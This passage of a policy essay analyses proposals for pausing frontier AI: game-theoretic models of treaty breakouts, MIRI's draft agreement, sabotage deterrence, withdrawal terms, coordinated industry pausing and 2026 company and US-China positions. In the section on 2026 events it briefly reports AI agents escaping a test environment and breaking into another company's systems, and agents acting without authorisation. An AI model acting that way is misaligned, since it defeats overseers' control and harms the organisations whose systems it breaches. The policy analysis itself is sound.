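A freeze would also have a downside, since chips run services that people want. In the game, the agreement would be impossible from the start if a freeze reduced the 2.5 each side gets from cooperation by more than about 0.24. A government that expects AI to bring large economic benefits might lose more than that.

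Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples each year, but it might grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* put the growth of OpenAI's stock of compute, measured in dollars, at around 2.2 times a year. Computing capacity grows faster because newer chips do more per dollar, but Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in scale to add about a year to lead times. In Plan A, growth slows to between 1.3 and 2 times a year from 2034. If compute doubled once a year, cooperation would remain possible for roughly three years under Gan's equations.

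These dates do not carry over directly to Plan A because its long pause begins at the level of top human experts. Gan's example pauses at the automated coder, where the same compute produces research only a tenth as fast. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, rather than the 3.2 times given by Gan's square-root rule. An explosion that would have taken a year when the deal began could take about two weeks by 2033 and less than a day by 2040, so detecting a violation within several days might be too late.

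The essay's alternative is to stop building chips and chip factories and let capability rise slowly through better software. The essay acknowledges that this may be the riskier way to raise capability, because larger models can reason in ways people can read and more efficient designs might not. But governments could add chips later if this went badly, while they would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres they had already built.

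The time available to respond also depends on whether a violator can use its new chips. In Gan's model, the follower secretly runs its whole national programme, including everything it has added since the pause began. If inspectors watched the declared data centres closely, a violator would have to rely on hidden chips instead.

Suppose a hidden project had a thirtieth of the leading companies' pre-deal compute, the figure in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Suppose also that it used each chip as productively as the leader and could still learn from the leader's methods. In Gan's equations, it would catch up in about 13 months whether it started at the beginning of the pause or two years later, because its hidden stock of chips would not grow. Good checks on declared data centres and new chips can therefore slow any fall in the catch-up time as well as detect violations. In the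 years before those checks work, Gan's version is closer to the real danger.

### Other assumptions behind the dates

Gan assumes that the leader loses its strategic position once the follower passes it. In the calibration, however, the follower's lead would not last, because once in front the follower has nothing left to copy and its own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. Even if the follower broke out at the start and the leader waited the full 36 months before restarting, the leader would finish first, at month 39.6. The breakout decides the contest only if the follower can use its lead while it lasts, perhaps to attack the leader's programme. A leader that cares only about finishing first therefore has much less reason to fear a breakout by a follower this weak. The follower has more to fear from a breakout by the leader, but the 12-month window for that case is an assumption.

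Every finding in the game is also true and public. In practice, inspectors can raise false alarms, and a restart after one would end an agreement that both sides were keeping. If false alarms occurred once every ten years on average, there would be a 26% chance of at least one during a three-year pause that both sides honored. Governments could investigate before acting, but each month of investigation would leave them one month less to respond. A delay of just two months moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

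The game covers a single decision, with no chance to renegotiate or rebuild trust. Gan notes that repeated renewals might make cooperation easier, since a government that cheats would also lose cooperation in later rounds. Renewals would help less if a successful first move left no later rounds, as with Fearon's gunslingers.

Finally, the cost of monitoring covers only resources, not the security cost that Coe and Vaynman emphasise. In Gan's example, monitoring originally costs 27 per unit and an agreement can start only if it costs less than 47, so adding a security cost of 20 would rule an agreement out. Inspections that exposed the leader's methods would also speed up diffusion and shorten the follower's initial catch-up time, which rises from 12 months to 14.9 when the diffusion rate is halved. Such inspections would therefore give the leader more information about violations but less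 time to act on it.

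## What would punish a breach, and how would an agreement end?

A government that detects a breakout in time still needs a response that will stop it. It could restart its own programme, which is the threat in Gan's model, but that would bring back the race the agreement was meant to prevent. MIRI's draft agreement covers most of the milder and harsher options.

### From inspection to attack

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If doubts remain, inspectors can demand access to the suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. The process could take as little as six days, which is quick enough if the response window lasts months. A government also loses little by demanding access, so a rival can easily believe that a worried government would do it.

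An Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. The Council also needs consensus to order extra monitoring, make a violator give up chips or call for sanctions. These terms could work against a smaller country, but not against the United States or China, the two countries that matter most.

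Governments can impose sanctions without the UN Security Council by restricting trade, freezing assets or refusing visas. The Council repeatedly sanctioned Iran over its nuclear programme, and lifted most of the sanctions after Iran accepted limits in 2015. It also sanctioned North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, but North Korea continued its nuclear programme. The United States and China have much larger economies than either country, and both can veto Security Council resolutions. Sanctions also tend to take years to work, while the follower in Gan's example needs at most 12 months to catch up. Sanctions are better suited to small breaches, such as a late declaration, than to a breakout.

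Cutting off a violator's chips is more direct. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the supply chain for the best AI hardware is so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it could credibly threaten to tighten the restrictions. China could do the most damage to American supplies by disrupting production in Taiwan, but that would risk a war. A cutoff would also leave the violator with the chips it already had, so it would do little against a project that was nearly finished.

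The harshest responses in MIRI's draft are "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Any party may take them on credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence, and the Council reviews them only afterwards. Except in emergencies, the party must try milder measures first. It must announce its target and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured attack.

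A great power seems unlikely to keep this promise while a rival is bombing its data centres. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A strike could stop work at a site within hours, but a nuclear-armed violator might doubt that its rival would dare to order one.

### Putting chips within the other side's reach

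A breach would be less tempting if the other side could already disable the violator's chips. Plan A would place new compute where the other side could reach it, so that a country that broke the deal would lose the advantage it wanted. Scher and colleagues mention three similar options, though their draft requires none of them. The two governments could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Manufacturers could make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. The parties could also move important data centres to third countries, where the chips could be confiscated or destroyed after a withdrawal.

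A threat to switch off chips is more believable than a threat of an air strike, because switching them off is fast and need not kill anyone. A threat not to renew a licence is even more believable, because governments can reverse that decision if the alarm was false.

But the violator would have to lose nearly all its compute. If its rival could reach 80% of that compute and shut it all down, the violator's research would still run at about 45% of its former speed under the square-root rule in Gan's model. The AI Futures Project's estimate, that a tenfold cut in compute slows progress sixfold, implies about 29%. The rival would need to be able to shut down 99% of the compute to slow research tenfold under the square-root rule. The violator could also copy its models and algorithms somewhere safe before it broke the agreement.

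Shutdown switches are themselves risky, since a government might use one during an unrelated crisis. In such a crisis, a country that relied heavily on AI might shut down its rival's chips first, for fear that the rival was about to do the same. Placing the data centres in a third country would avoid this only if both sides trusted the host to resist pressure.

### Mutual threats of sabotage

States may threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects even without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let a rival use AI to gain lasting dominance. Each would threaten to disable any project that seemed about to succeed. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but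 under MAIM a state acts before its rival finishes the project.

Responses would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to discuss in advance what would provoke each step, and to add inspections over time. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.

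In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that China would attack American AI projects and the United States would back down, assuming that the United States leads. This is the product of three personal judgements. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then attack the projects and delay them by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The first estimate depends on what Chinese leaders believe about AI. If they doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence, and the 70% falls to 30%, the result is about 11%.

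Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, objects that a nuclear attack is a clear red line and AI development has no equivalent. AI takes over research gradually, so a government could advance in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested them. But automated research is harder to notice than a national blackout, because it happens out of sight on a company's computers.

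This makes it hard for a rival to know when to act. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, points out that even developers struggle to predict what their next model will do, and a foreign government would have to judge it through spies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could threaten sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see. Abecassis also considers it plausible that a recursion could be too fast to detect and answer, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years.

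Sabotage might also only delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both continue more slowly. If delay does not deter a state that hopes for world dominance, its rival may threaten targets unrelated to AI, which makes a wider war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even if it only delays a project, because protecting data centres takes money and time, and a state that presses on reveals its intentions.

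They also argue that the race to superintelligence creates the danger of escalation, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government might attack anyway, and agreed intermediate steps could give it an alternative to war. But a government that has prepared to attack data centres may also act more quickly on poor intelligence.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cannot say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the greater nuclear risk. They argue that racing is in nobody's interest, partly because rivals could steal or sabotage the leader's models before the leader achieved dominance. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, it also gets 3 and the other gets 0.

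They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Yet with these payoffs a state never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. Deterrence could change this even if sabotage only delays a project. If the threat lowered a lone racer's average payoff by 0.5, to 2.5, each state would prefer restraint as long as it expected the other to hold back, which would make the game a stag hunt.

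Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any such deterrence to be temporary. As algorithms and chips improve and developers spread training across many sites, they will eventually be able to build frontier AI without large data centres that a rival could attack. Better security could also rule out quiet sabotage and leave missile strikes as the only option. Deterrence also requires both governments to believe that AI beyond some point is extremely dangerous or decisive. A government that regards its next model as an ordinary product will not expect an attack, and will see one as unprovoked aggression.

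They think deterrence deserves further study, especially if a catastrophe or a rival's dominance seems imminent, but they emphasize cooperation more. If breaking an agreement is worse for a developer than keeping it, careful developers are no longer at a disadvantage. MIRI's essay suggests drawing red lines much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can monitor. A compute agreement could define those lines and give inspectors access to check them.

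### Leaving without cheating

A party can also leave an agreement lawfully. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date, but a party could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave. He said that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue" states and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed, and neither reason involved cheating by Russia.

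A similar clause in an AI agreement would let a government leave because a third country was catching up, or because new results had convinced it that AI was safer or more valuable than it had thought. After leaving the missile treaty, the United States still had to develop the defences it wanted. A country that left an AI agreement might already own the chips it needed to start a previously forbidden training run the next day.

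The length of notice for withdrawal therefore matters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to match the members and started to build a data centre, members that gave notice at once could still stay ahead. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up.

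Scher and colleagues require a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and to surrender or disable its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries may still attack it later if it pursues superintelligence. These terms would remove most of the reason to leave. But a great power determined to build superintelligence would probably keep its chips, and the others would then have to use force or let it leave anyway.

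Harsh exit terms may also discourage governments from signing, especially if they don't know how valuable AI will become. Finke warns that an agreement that leaves governments too little freedom is more likely to be violated. Even if a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows a country to leave after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks the rise of an AI power outside the agreement might qualify. A surprise in AI capability could be weaker grounds for leaving, because the parties would have signed knowing that capability was hard to predict.

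### When would it be safe to resume?

None of the treaties Finke reviewed specifies what evidence would show that it had achieved its purpose and could end. For an AI agreement, that evidence depends on what the parties wanted to prevent. The conditions below draw on Finke's suggestions.

| Purpose of the agreement | Possible condition for resuming | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep AI under human control** | Researchers can explain a capable model's outputs through a complete set of concepts inside it | No precise, agreed test exists |
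| **Prevent catastrophic misuse** | A capable model withstands well-rewarded testers who try to make it produce harmful answers | One system survived 3,000 hours without anyone defeating it on all ten test cases, then several people did so within five days of a public challenge |
| **Limit social upheaval** | Each government submits a plan for job losses and international tension | A plan may fail |
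| **Stop rivals from racing** | Countries build frontier AI in a joint project | Any country whose membership is essential gains a veto |

Governments that signed for different reasons will want different conditions for ending the agreement. A government that feared losing control of AI might be ready to resume development once researchers had solved that problem. A rival that feared American dominance might then feel less safe, because the solution would make a superintelligence more useful to the United States as a weapon.

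The parties could ask a panel of experts to decide when to end the pause, but the panel might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the governments. A long period without accidents would be weak evidence that ending the pause is safe, because the models in use during it would be less capable than those that came after. Someone who wanted to prolong the pause could also cause accidents deliberately.

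Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

### A fixed date or a condition?

A fixed end date is easier for governments to accept when they disagree about AI. Suppose one government thinks researchers have a 20% chance each year of meeting a safety condition, while the other thinks the chance is 5%. If the pause lasts until the condition is met, the first government will expect it to last five years and the second will expect twenty. If the pause has a five-year limit, both know the most they can lose by agreeing to it. But the more pessimistic government will think there is a 77% chance that AI will still be unsafe when the limit expires.

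A review can also wrongly find that a condition for lifting restrictions has been met. If each review has an independent 5% chance of wrongly declaring AI safe, annual reviews over ten years have a 40% chance of at least one such error. Reviewing every three years lowers that chance to 14%, but may leave a useful technology restricted for up to three years longer than necessary.

The default when the governments can't agree may matter more than the date or the condition. Under Finke's proposal, the limits end unless the parties agree to keep them, so a government that wants to resume can reject every proposed condition and wait. MIRI's draft has no end date, so a government that wants to continue the pause can keep refusing to lift it.

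### How a planned restart could become a race

Finke warns that if AI developers expect an agreement to expire, they can prepare beforehand. They might buy chips, hire researchers and plan large training runs, and their governments might encourage them for fear that foreign companies were doing the same. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the parties would have about 1,000 times as much compute for a race after five years.

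As the date approached, each side would also have less future cooperation to lose by cheating. One government might start two months early to get ahead, and its rival, expecting this, might start three months early. Replacing the date with a safety condition would not entirely prevent this, since governments could still start early once researchers seemed close to meeting the condition.

The parties could limit these preparations, although Finke notes that this would make the agreement harder to enforce. They could also raise the cap gradually, as Finke envisages. If they tripled a cap of 10^24 FLOP every six months, it would pass 10^27 after seven steps, or three and a half years. After each step, they could test the new models before deciding whether to continue.

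A country that had accumulated enough chips could ignore the remaining steps of a gradual restart and immediately start a run at 10^27 FLOP. Governments that want a slow restart therefore have to limit chips from the beginning of the pause, or ensure that inspectors can still stop a large run when the pause ends.

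## Can AI companies restrain themselves without governments?

Governments would need a treaty to limit each other's AI, but a company can stop training a model whenever it likes. Companies, unlike rival states, also answer to courts. If two companies sign a contract to hold back, a court can penalise the one that breaks it, which eases the commitment problem that Fearon found between states. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company that cheats on a rival that holds back scores 4 instead of 3, so a penalty of more than 1 would remove the temptation.

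With AI, the penalty might have to be enormous. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic claimed a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to go public. A company that expected to win even 1% of that could treat a fine of several billion dollars as a cost of doing business.

Governments can also force a company to stop, but no authority can do the same to the United States or China. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in mid-2026 Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

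Companies have another reason to be careful, because their employees can leave for a competitor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that those companies then take much more interest in those practices.

Investors mostly push for speed. Before its share sale in November 2026, Anthropic warned them that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests. Its shares still rose 5% on the day it announced a delay in training, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (*Anthropic*, 2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors did not appear to punish this short delay.

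### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for AI developers with five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and using it, pauses work on similar models and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work too.
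4. The developer secures the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

This scheme, like a treaty with a trigger, could suit companies that disagree about AI, because those that expect few pauses lose little by joining. But Alaga and Schuett do not specify what counts as failing a test or which models are similar enough to pause. They want a high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but it would also let more dangerous models through.

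The scheme magnifies testing errors because one failed test pauses every developer. Suppose five developers each test four harmless models a year, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a model. The chance of at least one unnecessary industry-wide pause each year is then 64%, or 18% if the error rate is 1%. Alaga and Schuett also warn that a company that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

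They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who enforces it.

| Version | Who checks compliance? | Who decides when to resume? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Only whistleblowers and the public | Each developer | Money or prestige may outweigh public pressure |
| **Pausing agreement** | The other developers | The developers together | It may break competition law, and a developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
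| **Mutual auditor** | One auditor that tests every developer's models | The auditor | Developers may not want to give an auditor this much power |
| **Legal requirement** | A regulator | The regulator | Governments have to pass a law first |

Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor particularly promising because it combines consistent tests with a realistic chance of adoption. They accept voluntary pausing only as a temporary measure. A single developer that refuses to take part could cause severe harm, and developers that test their own models can choose tests the models will pass.

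### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. By June, Anthropic was arguing that the world needed the option to slow or pause AI development, with verification. The two positions are consistent, but a company, like a rival state, could make the same argument if it only wanted the others to stop.

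In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About a week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter. By one count, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories included nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

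The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people could sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI was or when a slowdown might be necessary. Some signatories thought an intelligence explosion was plausible within two years, while others did not know whether a slowdown would ever be needed. So people with very different forecasts can agree to prepare, though they would still have to settle their differences before using the tools.

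In August OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training after AI agents acted without authorisation. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios, and Anthropic wrote that its pause lasted several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models while it worked on safety and security. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of this decision as a reason for common standards.

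### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

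1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier development and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed Amodei too, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model would not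 address Amodei's main worry, which is that companies use their newest AI internally to build its successor.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown. This left the second step without the government support it needed.

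On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the Bulgarian news site Actualno points out in *Страх от загуба на контрол* that Anthropic had released two new frontier models in November.

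Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. He compares the wait to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

A fixed wait for each new model lengthens the development cycle by a larger percentage as development speeds up. Suppose a company needs 80 days to build each model with the help of the previous one. A 14-day wait makes the cycle 17.5% longer. If AI cuts the building time to 20 days, the same wait makes the cycle 70% longer. However fast AI becomes at research, a company that waits 14 days for each generation can complete at most 26 generations a year. With a 60-day wait the maximum is six, and with 90 days it is four. But the wait does not limit how much better each generation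 is, and researchers can keep using older models in the meantime.

### What embedded evaluators can confirm

Outside evaluators could check whether Anthropic observes the 14-day wait. METR, the organisation that measures AI time horizons, has placed six employees at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that these employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to these publicly.

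This is much better access than METR had before. For an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research, METR relied on a less redacted copy of the report, a draft of an internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists these sources. An evaluator who depends on such documents can find weaknesses in a company's account, but someone inside the company is more likely to notice what it leaves out.

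The METR team has no access to some information, including customer data, privileged legal advice and the design of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. METR could therefore announce that Anthropic had kept to a limit but might be unable to publish the figures that proved it, so a rival company would have to trust METR's judgement.

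Six people are also too few to watch everything. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, whose methods draw on decades of experience. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, and others have weaker rights than METR, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which needs the company's approval to publish.

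The arrangement resembles Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor, but METR lacks the auditor's main power, which is to make every participating developer pause and to decide when they may resume. METR can tell the public that something is wrong. The embarrassment of ignoring METR may be enough to make a company wait 14 days, but probably not to make it accept a costly year-long pause.

### The White House Accord

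On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and to have an independent board committee oversee the whole system.

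The Accord is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It does not create a common auditor or a standard way to test models, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains, so two companies could each pass an audit that the other would consider worthless. It also sets no limit on compute, capability or the pace of development, so Zuckerberg could welcome it as "a significant positive step" without accepting a joint slowdown.

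Two months later, the companies had mostly agreed on deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that they would each form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists these dates but no penalty for missing them.

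### Why there is still no joint limit

AI companies do not appear to have agreed on any verified joint limit by early December 2026. On 30 November, OpenAI was still asking other developers to adopt common thresholds, and it proposed basing the first on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. To compare models, it suggested combining several tests with perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at guessing how a text continues. The other tests would have to measure the gains from later stages of training, which perplexity does not capture.

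Competition law is one obstacle. The American Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement between competitors to limit output without weighing its benefits. A pact to delay new models could look like such an agreement, especially if the market leaders signed it. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition led to dangerous work. The Court ruled against the society, holding that the Act does not allow defendants to argue that competition itself is harmful.

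European law is somewhat more flexible. It exempts agreements that promote technical or economic progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, if the restrictions are indispensable and do not eliminate competition. Companies would have to show that a slowdown met these tests, which would be hard if they disagreed about how dangerous AI was.

Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they are not competition lawyers, suggest that each company could sign a separate agreement with a third party, such as the industry's Frontier Model Forum. This may offer less legal protection than it appears to, because American courts have sometimes treated separate contracts with one intermediary as a single agreement between competitors. A president's approval would not settle the legal question either. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies accused of fixing prices could not rely on the informal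 approval of government officials.

Companies have more freedom to share safety research or agree on how to test models, since neither requires them to produce less. Each can also slow down on its own and hope that others follow, as OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to admit evaluators. If companies want a binding limit on pace, they would face much less legal risk with an antitrust exemption from Congress or a law that imposed the limit on everyone. Alaga and Schuett note that other industries have received exemptions for matters of public importance. Amodei accepts that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and needs government support.

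Although the law allows a company to pause for longer on its own, companies have kept their pauses short because they fear falling behind. A legal exemption would let them negotiate, but they would still have to agree on a threshold and trust each other's reports.

### Do voluntary steps lead to law or replace it?

Amodei thinks voluntary steps can prepare the way for law. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic first supported transparency rules because nobody yet knew which dangers to regulate. Companies' disclosures could then provide the evidence for stricter laws. He now wants compulsory testing by outside experts and a government power to block dangerous models, as with aircraft. Because legislation takes time, he also argues that companies should set standards in the meantime. The Accord says it "may make sense to codify" its measures later.

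Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning that competition when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leading company has an interest in rules that preserve its lead. Voluntary promises can also give politicians a reason not to act. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes the Accord as a turn towards lighter regulation as calls for rules grow.

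A voluntary step is more likely to help lawmakers if it produces information they can use. METR's work at Anthropic should show what evaluators need to see, how many evaluators a company requires and which redactions cause disputes. A regulator could build on all of this. The Accord will give regulators much less to build on if each company chooses its own auditor and tests.

Legislation may be no stricter than what companies already do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but does not see how to write a requirement that would stop a reluctant company from complying only on paper. Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with Californian law and keeps a separate policy of its own. A weak federal law could reduce protection if it overrode stronger state laws, so Amodei wants any federal bill to set a minimum that states can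 exceed.

Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. But he considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. An American law could make every American company slow down together, but it would not bind developers in China.

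## Would the United States and China agree?

A limit that binds developers in both countries needs the consent of both governments. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in the first eleven months of 2026 and discussed the dangers of AI, but neither has publicly offered to slow its development.

### What each government says it wants

American officials want to keep their country's lead in AI. In September, the day after Xi ended a visit to Washington, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). His administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI. In November he told an audience in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. However, Frudd (2026), in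 *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, quotes him as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that "whoever wins SI wins".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, argues that Chinese models are dangerous because attackers use them to break into computers, and that the best defence is for American companies to stay at the frontier. He therefore treats a danger from AI as a reason to develop it faster. Fear of AI moves a government towards restraint only if it fears its own systems as well as its rival's.

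Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to the state-run newspaper Global Times (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). It also objects to American limits on chip sales, which a ministry spokesman called "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" at a briefing (Global Times, *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*). None of these statements proposes a pause or a compute cap, and a government can promise to keep AI under human control however fast it develops the technology.

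Senior Chinese experts rejected a general slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong in early December, after Amodei and Altman published new essays about the dangers of AI. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, who directs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, as saying "Development is paramount." Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He pointed to civil aviation, which combines strict safety rules with steady innovation.

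As an exception, Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. American advocates of a pause worry about much the same systems, so a narrow ban might appeal to both. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that a company may not know in advance when a model will cross such a limit. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* also reports that Xue thinks AI has already begun to help improve itself.

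The cooperation proposed at the forum was limited to reporting. Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. A verified compute limit would probably require admitting foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres, but press accounts of the forum mention no proposal to do so.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and China complained there about American restrictions, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). That November, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

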